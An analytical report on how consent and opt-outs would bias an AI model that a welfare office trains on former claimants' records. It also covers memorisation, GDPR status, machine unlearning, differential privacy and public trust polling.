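Meng found a similar loss of accuracy in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

If the office only wants to know how many people fell behind, it would do better to follow up 500 randomly chosen former claimants until nearly all of them answer. It can't estimate ρ from the records it has, because everyone in them consented, so it needs a count from outside those records.

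### How many people agree

The main evidence on agreement rates comes from health research. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna et al., 2023) reviewed 15 studies that asked people about reusing their medical records. Thirteen used an opt-in, and on average 84% of the people they approached agreed. The one study that used only an opt-out, in Minnesota, kept 96.8%. The remaining study, in South Australia, randomly assigned 1,129 new mothers to receive an opt-in or an opt-out letter about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group 21% agreed, while 95.6% of the opt-out group stayed in.

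The 84% consent rate is a poor guide for an office that writes to people. Three large studies account for 83% of the people in it, and all three sought consent under favourable conditions. In one, parents were asked at the end of a telephone interview they had already agreed to. In another, the question was in the paperwork at a hospital's registration desk, and in the third, a clinician asked cancer patients at their first visit. Together, these three studies had a consent rate of 88%, compared with 66% for the other ten. The median across all 13 studies was also 66%.

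Requests by post did worse, at 56.5%. Reminders probably help, but less than the review suggests. It reports 75.5% for the five postal studies that sent them, but the figures it lists for those studies come to 61%. Studies without reminders got 53%.

The Australian letter is the closest match to the welfare office's situation, but 21% may be optimistic. The mothers had given birth at the hospital a few months earlier, while a former claimant may not have heard from the office for six years. In an American study of health plan members, only 26 of 140 people agreed after two letters and a telephone call.

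De Man and colleagues also found higher agreement with broad consent (90.1%) than with consent to one study (79.2%), and they suggest broad consent as a good alternative. But the four studies that used broad consent mostly asked people in hospital or at the start of treatment, while eight of the ten others asked by post, so the setting could explain the whole difference.

### Who agrees

According to the review, people who opt in are more likely to be men, better educated, richer and healthier. Each of these findings rests on one or two studies. Only one of four studies found a difference between men and women, and the results for age are contradictory. The evidence on education and money is somewhat better. Australian mothers in the highest income group were twice as likely to agree as those in the lowest, and British patients in deprived areas were less likely to agree than those in affluent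 ones.

The clearest finding on health comes from a New Zealand breast cancer register, and it shows that a high agreement rate isn't always enough. About 90% of patients were in the register, but the cancer had spread in 13% of those outside it and only 3% of those inside. By the formula, a register of consenting patients would put the share with advanced disease at 3% when it was really about 4%, and so miss a quarter of the problem. (Some of those outside may never have received a form.)

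The review found few differences between people who stayed in and those who opted out. That is weak evidence, because only 25 of the Australian mothers opted out, and a test on so few people will miss all but the largest differences. The better reason to expect less bias from an opt-out is that it leaves only a small share of people out of the data.

Asking for consent made Canada's stroke registry unrepresentative. Nurses in hospitals asked stroke patients or their families for permission to include them, and enrolled between two-fifths and half of those eligible. Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 7% of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with about 22% of the others. The death rate among all eligible patients was therefore around 15%, twice the rate among those enrolled. Few of the missing patients had refused, and many had died or gone home before a nurse could reach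 them. A welfare office that asked for consent by letter would have the same difficulty reaching people who are in hospital, in prison or homeless.

### UK Biobank's volunteers

UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people and 5.45% joined, as Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*. The participation rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of volunteers smoked, compared with 22% in the general population. At ages 70 to 74, death rates among volunteers were lower than the national rates for the same sex, by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women.

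Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared UK Biobank volunteers with census records for the same ages and areas. In the census, 3.3% were unemployed and 6.9% were unable to work, against 1.6% and 3.3% of volunteers. These two groups, which a welfare office most needs in its data, were about half as common among volunteers as in the census.

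Fry and colleagues, who include UK Biobank's chief executive, accept that the volunteers are unrepresentative but argue that links between a risk factor and a disease can still hold for everyone. For example, smoking damages the lungs of volunteers and non-volunteers alike. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* supports this argument by citing a comparison with 18 other long-running studies, where the links had the same direction but not the same size.

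Van Alten and colleagues tested 21 links between everyday characteristics such as age, work and health. All of them differed from the census, and some were reversed. Volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, whereas in the census older people were about five percentage points more likely to report it. This is probably because few older people in poor health travelled to an assessment centre.

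The two sides were mostly looking at different kinds of effects. A strong biological effect can still show up in a skewed sample, but weaker links between work, housing and health are much easier to distort, and a welfare model consists almost entirely of such links.

### From averages to predictions

A prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome for people with given characteristics, so it can tolerate some refusals that would distort an average. Suppose 200 of 1,000 former claimants who moved house often became long-term unemployed. If half of the 1,000 refuse, regardless of whether they became long-term unemployed, 500 remain in the data, including 100 who did. The rate is still 20%, though the office has fewer examples from which to estimate it.

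Suppose the people who became long-term unemployed are angrier with the office, so 60% of them refuse, compared with 30% of the others. The data then contain 640 people, 80 of whom became long-term unemployed, and the rate falls to 12.5%. If the office offers early help to anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, it will no longer contact people in this group, although one in five of them needs help.

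The model is safe in the first case because the characteristics in the files fully account for who refuses. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) sets the same condition for genetic research on volunteers. The office can partly meet this condition by recording characteristics that make people refuse, such as a past sanction or a lost appeal. But the office would then hold more sensitive details about everyone, and some reasons for refusing will never be in a file.

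If refusal depends only on the outcome, the damage is still fairly easy to repair. A model such as logistic regression will understate everyone's odds by the same factor but still rank people in the right order. Once the office knows the true total, it can raise all the scores together.

Refusal is harder to correct for when it depends on the outcome and a characteristic together. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% had a rare cancer, with no link between the two. When opt-outs depended on only one of the conditions, the researchers found no link. When opt-outs depended on both, a false link could appear. For example, if 97% of people with neither condition stayed in the data, along with 90% of those with one and 60% of those with both, anxiety would seem to cut the odds of the cancer by 28%. A welfare model could make the same mistake about disability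 and long-term unemployment if disabled people who had been unemployed long-term were especially likely to refuse. It would then underestimate disabled claimants' risk of long-term unemployment.

#### Small groups

Refusals also hurt small groups first, even when they are random. In another of their examples, Tazare and colleagues imagine a cancer whose incidence rises from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With the records of 10 million adults, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 5% opt out at random, the chance falls only slightly, to 78%, but if 20% do, it falls to 71%.

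The welfare office would lose far more data with an opt-in. Suppose 2,000 of its million former claimants are care leavers, people who grew up in state care, and 400 of them became long-term unemployed. An opt-out rate of 5.7% would leave about 377 of those cases. If only 10% of care leavers answer a consent letter, about 40 remain, too few for the model to learn much about what helped or harmed them. It would mostly make the same predictions for care leavers as for other people of their age.

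### A model trained on volunteers and tested on Danes

Delphi-2M shows how well a model trained on volunteers works on a wider population. Like Foresight, the model trained on NHS records, it predicts a person's next diagnosis from earlier events, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers, then ran it without adjustment on 1.93 million people in Denmark's national health registers, which cover the whole population.

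The model averaged 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 on later records of the British volunteers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. That is a small loss, given that only about one in 18 of the people UK Biobank invited joined. It is the best evidence here that a model trained on consenting people can be useful for others.

However, this scale measures only whether the model ranks people correctly, so a model that halved everyone's predicted risk would score just as well. Part of the drop may also have nothing to do with volunteering, because the Danish files had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight, and Denmark has its own ways of recording disease. A cleaner test would compare two models for the same population, one trained on volunteers and one on everybody. Foresight might have made such a comparison possible for England, but its evaluations are unpublished.

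Shmatko and colleagues found distortions in the predictions. UK Biobank recruited only living people, mostly aged between 40 and 70, so its records contain no deaths before recruitment and make mortality look lower than it was. Some volunteers' hospital or GP records were also missing for part of the time. The model used those gaps as information about health, so it predicted hospital-recorded diseases at about ten times the rate for people who already had a hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some is an artefact of how UK Biobank assembled its records.

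A welfare office should worry more than a medical researcher might about whether risk scores are too high or too low overall. If the office helps the 1,000 people with the highest scores, the ranking is what matters. But a model that understates every risk will leave people without help if the office helps everyone above a fixed risk or plans its staffing from the predicted total.

### Simulated refusals

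To test consent bias directly, researchers would remove the records of people likely to refuse from a public agency's training data, retrain the model and measure the difference. Recent simulations cover parts of this test.

Most research on deleting people's data from models removes records at random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, object that real requests won't be random, because they depend on people's characteristics, their social circles and the data. In experiments on image recognition, they removed the records that contributed most to the model's accuracy, which clearly hurt the model more than removing the same number at random.

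These experiments also apply to opt-outs before training, because perfectly removing a record leaves the same model as never training on it. But they assume the most damaging pattern of refusals, so their results are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The worst case becomes a bit more likely when people coordinate. If an advice charity persuaded everyone who had won an appeal against the office to opt out, the model would lose the cases in which the office had been wrong, which may be its most instructive records.

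*Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) removed between 5% and 45% of the training data, sometimes from only one group. Its proposed shortcut fell further short of full retraining as more records were removed. This mainly measures the shortcut's shortfall against retraining, but it suggests that a method that works at a 5% refusal rate may not work at 45%.

The office could run its own simulation before it chooses a permission model. It would take claims it may lawfully analyse, delete records according to several plausible patterns of refusal, train an AI system on what remains in each case, and test each system on claims from which nobody has been removed. If even a pessimistic pattern makes little difference, the evidence Ploug demands would count against the office, and it couldn't use data quality as a reason not to ask permission.

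### Weighting

The usual correction for uneven consent rates is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people from groups that consent less often. If 10% of former claimants under 30 agree and 30% of those over 50 do, each younger person in the data counts as ten people and each older person as about three.

Van Alten and colleagues did this for UK Biobank. They used the census to estimate each volunteer's probability of joining from characteristics such as age, education, work, housing and self-reported health, and weighted the volunteers accordingly. On average, the weighting removed 87% of the bias in the links they tested between yes-or-no characteristics. It removed 69% when they left the two characteristics in each link out of the weights. The lower figure is the better guide for outcomes that a census doesn't record.

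Weighting also reduces precision because a few people represent very many. The weighted data were only as informative as a representative sample 32% of the size.

*Weight a Minute* (2025) generalised the results of simulated clinical trials to different target populations and found that weighting to the wrong population could produce more bias than not weighting at all. A welfare office would make this mistake if it weighted its volunteers to match the national census, because claimants are younger or poorer than the country as a whole. It should weight them to match its own register of claims.

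Weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely missing from the data. If no rough sleepers agreed, the data has none of their records to count more than once.

#### When the reasons for refusing are only partly known

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) describes a way to estimate how badly a model might perform on the whole population. The method requires detailed records from participants, the population's make-up on a few characteristics that affect participation, such as age and income, and population averages for everything else.

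The method first applies ordinary weighting on the known characteristics. It then looks for other characteristics that seem to affect participation, such as disability, and assumes the worst about them. For each combination of facts and outcome, it finds the level of disability at which that combination is most common, and weights the model's errors as if everyone were at that level. This gives an upper limit on the model's average error.

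Liu and colleagues report that the ceiling was close to the true error in three settings: artificial data, an American health dataset from which they had deliberately removed people, and hospital records with real selection. But if something unrecorded, such as anger at the office, affected both refusal and the outcome, the ceiling would be too low and the office wouldn't know.

### Checking against full counts

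Unlike UK Biobank, the welfare office already holds the claims of the people who refuse. It mustn't train on those claims, but the yearly totals it produces for its accounts and official statistics include everybody. Comparing the model with these totals reveals consent bias without training on any refuser's record. The totals belong on the form's list of uses that a refusal doesn't stop.

Before it copies any records, the office can calculate the refusal rate for each age group, region and type of benefit. *The ‘DPIA+’*, which argues for adding equality checks to data protection assessments, cites a regional NHS research programme that devoted much of its equality assessment to the national opt-out. If the rates differ widely, some groups may be underrepresented in the data, and the office still has time to send reminders or visit a hostel.

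The second comparison, made after training, is between the model's predictions and official totals. If the model predicts 6,050 cases of rent arrears among 100,000 claimants and the official total is 10,000, the office can raise all the scores until the totals agree. It has to adjust each large group separately, since a model can get the overall total right while overstating the risk for older people and understating it for younger people.

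The best way to check the model is to compare its predictions with what happens to new claimants, because the office scores all of them, including the kind of people who refuse to let their records be used for training. But if the office has helped claimants with high scores, many will have found work, and their scores will look like false alarms. The office should therefore run the model for a few months without showing anyone the scores before making the comparison.

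Hospitals have used a similar check. *Prediction without intervention* describes a model for predicting which patients would miss appointments. Before using it, the developers checked its accuracy separately for Black and white patients. Staff then telephoned the patients at risk. Missed appointments fell, mostly among Black patients, and the gap between the groups narrowed.

An agency that shares its data should also tell later users who is missing. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* is a set of eye scans from London. According to its description, it excludes patients who opted out, and the description gives opt-out rates by sex and age. Those rates are for the population, though, and the developers can't say how the missing patients' eyes differed from the rest.

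All these checks work only for groups that the office records and that are large enough that a real error can be distinguished from chance. If the model predicts 5 cases in a group of 40 people and 8 occur, the difference could easily be chance.

### Errors that remain when nobody refuses

A complete set of records can still be inaccurate. People who were entitled to a benefit but never claimed it aren't in the files. Those who rarely contact an agency have sparse files, so a model may wrongly predict that they don't need help. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a review of models built on health records, lists coding mistakes and incomplete entries among the common sources of bias.

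*Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) measured one such defect. Medical records show which treatment a doctor prescribed, but some patients don't follow it, so a model trained on the records links their outcomes to treatments they didn't follow. The researchers kept the training set at 300 patients and raised the share who hadn't followed their treatment from 0% to 90%. Accuracy fell by 3% for one type of model and 5% for another, and the differences between Black and non-Black patients grew. Removing these patients improved the model, even though it left less data.

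Welfare files could easily mislead in the same way. A claim that closes because someone found a job may look the same as one that closes because they gave up after a sanction. If 10% of claimants needed help and the files recorded one in ten of those as successes for this reason, the recorded rate would be 9%, one percentage point too low. That error is more than three times the one from a 5.7% opt-out in the worked example, and the office could reduce it by asking people why their claims ended.

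## Honouring a refusal after the model has been trained

Some refusals will reach the welfare office after it has trained its model. A former claimant may open the letter a month late, or opt out because of a newspaper story. The office can delete her claim from the training copy the same day, but that does not change the model it has already trained.

### What remains after the office deletes a claim

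Of the 1,000 former claimants who often moved house, 200 became long-term unemployed. A model trained on their records estimates that group's risk at 20%. If one of the 200 withdraws, the figure should be 19.92% (199 out of 999), but it stays at 20% until the office recalculates it. Nobody can pick her contribution out of the model because it is mixed with those of 999 other people.

Larger models are harder to correct. The training software works through the records in batches and slightly adjusts millions of numbers after each batch. Every adjustment starts from the result of the earlier ones, so a record also influences what the model learns from later batches. According to *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025), this makes it difficult to remove a record fully by logging the adjustments it caused and subtracting them later.

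A trace of 0.08 percentage points does nobody much harm, but a trace can do more harm when few people share a characteristic. Suppose the model has a separate adjustment for each town, and one town had a single claimant, who became long-term unemployed. The software will set that town's adjustment very high, and anyone who can read the model's numbers can learn what happened to her. This is memorisation, where a model retains details of particular people's records as well as general patterns.

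### Tests on models trained on health records

Memorisation matters more in models like Foresight, which generate a medical history event by event, but it is also hard to recognise in them. A model that predicts depression for someone taking antidepressants may have learned that the two are linked, rather than memorised that person's record.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, dealt with this by comparing patients whose records were in the training data with patients whose records weren't. General medical knowledge should help equally with both groups, so any advantage for the first group points to memorisation. They trained a model on the hospital records of 228,508 American patients and ran three tests:

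- **Continuing a record.** The model received part of a patient's history and predicted the next 100 entries. Even with long histories, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients.
- **Revealing depression.** The model received a short opening stretch of each record that didn't mention depression, although every patient tested had that diagnosis. The best version produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others.
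- **Recalling a random label.** In a second model, the researchers attached an A or a B to each record at random. No medical knowledge can predict such a label. The model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, which is pure guessing, for the others.

The third test is the most informative because it shows that the model retained a little about its training patients as a group. But the score is close to chance, and few individual labels could be recovered with any confidence. The depression result is weaker evidence of safety because the prompts were deliberately short and the diagnosis can appear later in a record than the test covered.

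The researchers also trained a model on only 1,000 patients for so long that it fitted their records too closely, and it recalled the random labels almost perfectly. An office that loses most of its claims under an opt-in should therefore also reduce the size of its model, or it may expose the people who agreed.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model trained on the same hospital data. Given only a patient's age, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts. Given the first 50 entries of a record, it did so for a mental health diagnosis in 202 cases and was right in 72% of them. Somebody who already knows a lot about a patient can therefore learn more from the model, though much of this is ordinary inference. In one case the model predicted HIV from a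 very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might.

The researchers were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts from very little information. Even that prediction could reflect a general pattern, since heavy drinkers fall more often. The researchers recommend extra caution with patients over 85 and those with rare diagnoses, whose records are easier to recognise if anything leaks.

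These results are fairly reassuring about models trained on coded records, but they cover only the attacks the researchers tried. They don't cover a language model trained on caseworkers' notes, which contain names and whole sentences about people.

### Whether the model is personal data

If a model contains personal data, people's GDPR rights, including the right to erasure, can apply to the model itself. If it doesn't, a former claimant who refuses after training has rights only over the copies of her claim.

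The European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. Regulators have to judge each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining the data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

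A model is anonymous only if the chance of recovering personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. One identifiable person, such as the only claimant in a small town, would therefore be enough to make a benefits office's whole model personal data, although the office could fix this by merging small towns in the data. An internal model that only staff can reach may need less testing than a public one. Passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in that test. The agency also has to document why it considers the model anonymous.

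Other authorities have moved towards this case-by-case view. Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data (IAPP, *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*), but he abandoned that position at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025. The French regulator CNIL, in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), accepts that some models are anonymous and applies the GDPR to those from which people can extract personal data by reasonably likely means.

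The Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026, offer a more practical test. An assessor can compare what the model reveals about a person with what it would reveal if the developer had left out her record. If the two match, the information comes from the population, not from her. In the draft's example, a bank uses old loan records to judge a new applicant, and this doesn't by itself make those records personal data. By that reasoning, the early-help model could score new claimants and still be anonymous with respect to the former ones.

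Copyright courts have considered whether a trained model contains the works used to train it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the Munich court treated a song as reproduced if technical means can make it perceptible from the model's parameters. In November 2025 the British High Court held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The facts of the two cases differed, although The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the approaches as contradictory. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the British judge had no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works. Neither ruling binds a data protection authority, but both courts looked at what the model had retained.

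#### Models trained unlawfully

If an agency had no legal ground for the training, a regulator can fine it, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully used records. If those records cannot be removed separately, the regulator may order the agency to delete the whole dataset or even the model, where that is proportionate. The Board mentions retraining as a possible remedy, so an office that can quickly rebuild its model without the disputed claims is more likely to keep its service running.

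The consequences for later use depend on what the model retains:

| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the same agency uses it | The regulator decides case by case whether the later use is lawful too |
| The model retains personal data, and another agency uses it | The second agency must have checked where the model came from, for instance whether a regulator had found a breach |
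| The model is truly anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, though the regulator can still act on the training |

The rule in the last row is more lenient than Datatilsynet's position on NAV in Norway, that an agency may use a model only if the agency developed it lawfully. The rule also gives a careless agency an incentive to train first and argue about anonymity afterwards. The Board partly guards against this by refusing to accept an unsupported claim that a model is anonymous.

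### Five ways to deal with a late refusal

The law may not require the office to do anything to an anonymous model, but the office has told people they can refuse. Its options differ a good deal in cost:

| Option | Extra cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date announced in advance | Almost none | A claim never enters the model if the person refuses in time |
| Exclusion from the next version | Little, if the office rebuilds the model anyway | The next model learns nothing from the claim; the current one stays in use until then |
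| Full retraining at once | A complete training run, with new tests and approval | The same as exclusion, but sooner |
| Training in separable parts | Less computing for each refusal, but often a less accurate model | The same as full retraining, if the office redoes every affected part |
| Approximate unlearning | Little computing, plus a difficult audit | Nothing firm |

A cut-off date for refusals works best if people have time to refuse before it. *Informing data subjects*, from the French regulator CNIL, gives a further reason to leave time between the notice and the training, which is that people's rights are hard to exercise on the model afterwards.

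**Exclusion from the next version** works only if the office trains that version from scratch. Developers often save time by adjusting last year's model with new data, which would carry forward the influence of the refused claims. The office also has to withdraw the old version everywhere. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, one periodic retraining can answer many requests together, and a developer can require by contract that users run only the updated version. Any agency that receives a copy of the model should agree to such a clause.

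Full retraining takes little computing for a simple model and a lot for a large one. Stibbe and colleagues' model, which is small by current standards, trained for the full four days allotted to it. The greater burden for an agency is probably staff time, because each new version needs the same checks as the first.

**Training in separable parts** means dividing the claims into, for example, 20 groups, training a small model on each and combining their predictions. When somebody refuses, the office retrains only the model that used their claim, as *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) explains. This avoids most of the retraining for a single refusal but much less for a batch. Ten refusals at random would fall into about eight of the 20 groups, and 100 would reach almost all of them. Predictions also get worse for small categories of claimants, because each model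 would train on only about 100 of the 2,000 care leavers, 20 of whom became long-term unemployed.

**Approximate unlearning** adjusts a trained model's parameters so that it resembles a model trained without the record. The strictest version, certified removal, requires a mathematical guarantee that the two models are close. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) associates such guarantees mainly with simpler models. An office with a simple model could retrain it without the record instead.

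For complex models, the evidence on unlearning is discouraging. *Gradient Concentration* cites studies in which the apparent forgetting failed against deliberately corrupted training data, and in which a few examples were enough to reverse it. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* finds that unlearning methods often can't precisely control how completely they remove a record.

Approximate unlearning methods may also harm people who never refused. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that unlearning may not protect the removed records enough, while raising the privacy risk for those that stay. One possible reason is that erasing what similar records have in common makes the remaining ones easier to distinguish. A welfare office shouldn't rely on such a method to tell people that it has removed their claims. *Do Influence-Derived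 Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes the argument that outsiders must be able to audit a claim of deletion against the algorithm the developer actually implemented.

### How long a refusal waits

Suppose the office holds one million claims, one per person, and 5.7% of those people (57,000) opt out. If nine in ten of them do so before the deadline, 51,300 claims are left out of the first model's training data, and the other 5,700 people refuse too late for theirs to be excluded.

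Retraining a model like Stibbe and colleagues' as soon as each late refusal arrives would be impractical. At four days a run, 5,700 refusals would take 22,800 days, or about 62 years. One rebuild can deal with all of them together, so the useful question is how long those people have to wait.

The office's letter gave 1 May as the deadline and 1 June as the date for copying the claims. Suppose that training and testing take three months and the new model replaces the old one on 1 September. A person who refuses on 2 May has just missed the deadline. Her claim goes into this year's model, which the office uses until the following September:

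longest wait = time between cut-offs + time from cut-off to replacement = 12 + 4 = 16 months

If late refusals arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is 10 months. The office could cut the longest wait to 15 months by checking for refusals again on the day it copies the claims, or to 10 months by rebuilding twice a year. It should also be ready to do an extra rebuild if refusals jump, and a sensible threshold would be more than 1% of people refusing after the cut-off.

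If a yearly rebuild is delayed, for instance because the budget runs out, the 16 months become indefinite. The model therefore needs an expiry date, after which the office switches it off whether or not a replacement is ready.

### Limiting what a late refusal leaves behind

The office can make the wait matter less by keeping the model inside its secure data environment, as NHS England did with Foresight. Caseworkers would see scores for new claimants but could not copy or probe the model. medConfidential proposes that only checked findings, such as which patients do better on a particular drug, should leave the environment. That rule suits research but not a tool that scores individuals, so the office would have to let scores out and limit who can request them.

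**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the model. The training software caps each record's contribution and adds random noise. For any model M that the training could produce, the strictest form guarantees that:

P(M with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(M without her record)

Under differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) means the model reveals less about whether a person's claim was in the training data. If an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that it was, seeing the model could raise that to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the limit is over 99%, which is hardly a limit. An agency that advertises differential privacy should therefore publish its ε.

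Differential privacy reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. If the office publishes a count of long-term unemployed people with ε at 0.1, the standard method changes the count by about 10 on average. For 400 cases among 2,000 care leavers, that moves the rate by half a percentage point. For 8 cases in a group of 40, the average error is larger than the count itself. The loss is usually worse for a model than for a single count, because the model has to share the same ε among many numbers.

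Differential privacy helps people who refuse late, because it makes the model nearly the same as one trained without any one of them. But the protection weakens when many people refuse together, since an ε of 0.1 for one person becomes an ε of 10 for a group of 100. It also does not help someone who objects to the model's purpose, because her record still helped to build it.

### A promise the office can keep

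The office could write this on its form:

> If you refuse by 1 May, we will not use your claim to train any model. If you refuse later, we will delete your claim from our training files within a month and leave it out of every model we build after the next 1 May. Within 16 months of your refusal, we will stop using any model trained on your claim, even if we have no replacement.

The office can check each part of its promise to people who refuse after training against a list of refusals, a record of which claims went into each version of the model, and the date it switched off the old model. An office that has destroyed the key to its coded files must drop the promise to delete these people's claims and say so on the form.

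An office can't honestly write "You can remove your data from our AI at any time." A citizen reading that would expect the model to change when she asks for removal, but it won't change until the office retrains it.

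## Testing public trust and deciding collectively

The welfare office could keep every promise on its form and still lose people's trust, and it might not notice until fewer people applied for help. It can learn about trust from polls, people's choices in experiments and their responses to real letters. These often give different results, so a poll alone may not predict how people will choose or act.

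### What people tell pollsters

The most recent detailed polling is British and concerns health records. Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 UK adults between 14 and 18 May 2026, in the third wave of a tracker that began in July 2025. It reports that 89% were comfortable with the use of their own health data, but this total includes 49% who said it depended on the situation. The other 40% were comfortable outright, so six in ten people had conditions or objections.

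Support was much lower for the use closest to AI training. Only 35% supported using patient data to develop and improve digital tools.

In the tracker, the share of respondents who were confident that the health service has strong protections for their data fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026. If both waves had similar sample sizes, the true fall was probably between 2 and 10 percentage points. NHS England's 2024 survey found that 83% trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure, but it offered no "unsure" option, which 27% chose in the tracker. About a fifth gave a negative answer in both surveys. An agency that changes its question between surveys can therefore make trust appear to collapse or hide a real collapse.

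Understanding Patient Data also concludes that people who opt out are better informed than average. Among those who said they had opted out, 83% used the NHS app, compared with 74% overall, and 64% were confident in the protections, compared with 52% overall. They were more likely to support using patient data for digital tools (42% against 35%). Understanding Patient Data interprets this as informed caution rather than hostility.

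This may be true, but the evidence is weak because most people who say they have opted out are not on the national register. Women in the poll were less likely than men to report an opt-out, while the register shows the reverse. The poll found that 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their data said they had opted out. That must refer to the 40% who were comfortable outright, because 41% of the larger group would be more people than reported an opt-out. So people with no stated reservations account for about 16 of the 27 percentage points of reported opt-outs. Some may want control as a matter of principle, and others may have misunderstood the question. A pollster could find out by asking respondents for permission to check their answers against the register.

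### News about Palantir and UK Biobank

The May poll asked people whether they remembered news stories about Palantir's NHS contract, the UK Biobank data offered for sale, and the planned Single Patient Record, which would join up each patient's files in England. It asked those who did how the stories had affected them.

| Story | Remembered it | More supportive of data use | Opposite answer | More likely to opt out or stay out | Opposite answer |
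|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 33% | 35% | 33% | 41% | 29% |
| UK Biobank | 31% | 43% | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Single Patient Record | 40% | 51% | 17% | 30% | 37% |

The first two rows are each based on about 400 people, so their percentages could be off by about five points. Understanding Patient Data sometimes describes the "opposite answer" as becoming less supportive and sometimes as not becoming more supportive, which would also include people whose support didn't change.

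The Palantir result is plausible, because people can support medical research and still withdraw their records if they distrust one supplier. The UK Biobank result is hard to take literally, since it would mean that hearing volunteers' records had been offered for sale made 43% of those who remembered the story keener on sharing. They were probably reporting how they felt about medical research in general. Nobody had asked the same people before the story broke, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

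Stated intentions were also a poor guide to what people did next. Among those who hadn't opted out, 19% (about 14% of all respondents) said they were quite or very likely to. Between the end of May and 23 June, the share of patients on England's opt-out register rose by about a tenth of a percentage point. Many of those who said "likely" may still act, especially if there is another scandal. The share who were unsure had risen from 38% to 49% since July 2025.

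*Health data in the headlines* (2026), which the consultancy Portland researched for Understanding Patient Data, covers 1,329 articles published between March 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 45% were positive and 43% negative. But 55% of articles in the national media were negative, while 57% of those in the healthcare trade press were positive. Portland estimates that the outlets focusing on risk reach 110 times as many people as those focusing on benefits.

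That ratio is much less reliable than it looks. It compares monthly visitor counts for whole websites, which include people who came for other content, such as football. The national total of about 472 million is nearly seven times the UK population because it counts the same person once for each site they visit.

Only 44 articles covered consent and opting out, and 93% of them were negative. Their number tripled between mid-April and June 2026 as opt-outs rose. The articles may have prompted people to opt out, the rise in opt-outs may have drawn the coverage, or the Palantir dispute may have caused both. Whatever the cause, the welfare office should expect people to hear about its opt-out from somebody who is urging them to use it.

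### What people choose in experiments

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers describe different arrangements to different people and compare their answers. Because the researchers assign the descriptions at random, any difference in the answers must come from the arrangements or from chance.

eMERGE, a network of American health systems that links genetic data with medical records, ran one of the largest. It asked patients about an imaginary biobank. One group read that the biobank would use tiered consent, where people agree to some uses and refuse others, and would control access to the data. Another read about broad consent with controlled access, and a third about broad consent with open sharing. About 13,000 people answered. According to *Studying the impact of translational genomic research*, about two-thirds were willing to take part whichever version they read. Among the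 5,737 respondents with young children, 55% would enrol their youngest child, again with no difference between the versions, as *Parents’ attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobanks* reports.

The survey may understate how much the permission model matters. Only 15.8% of eligible patients replied, and the rest may care more about consent than those who did. Each respondent also saw only one version, so nobody knew that a stricter one existed.

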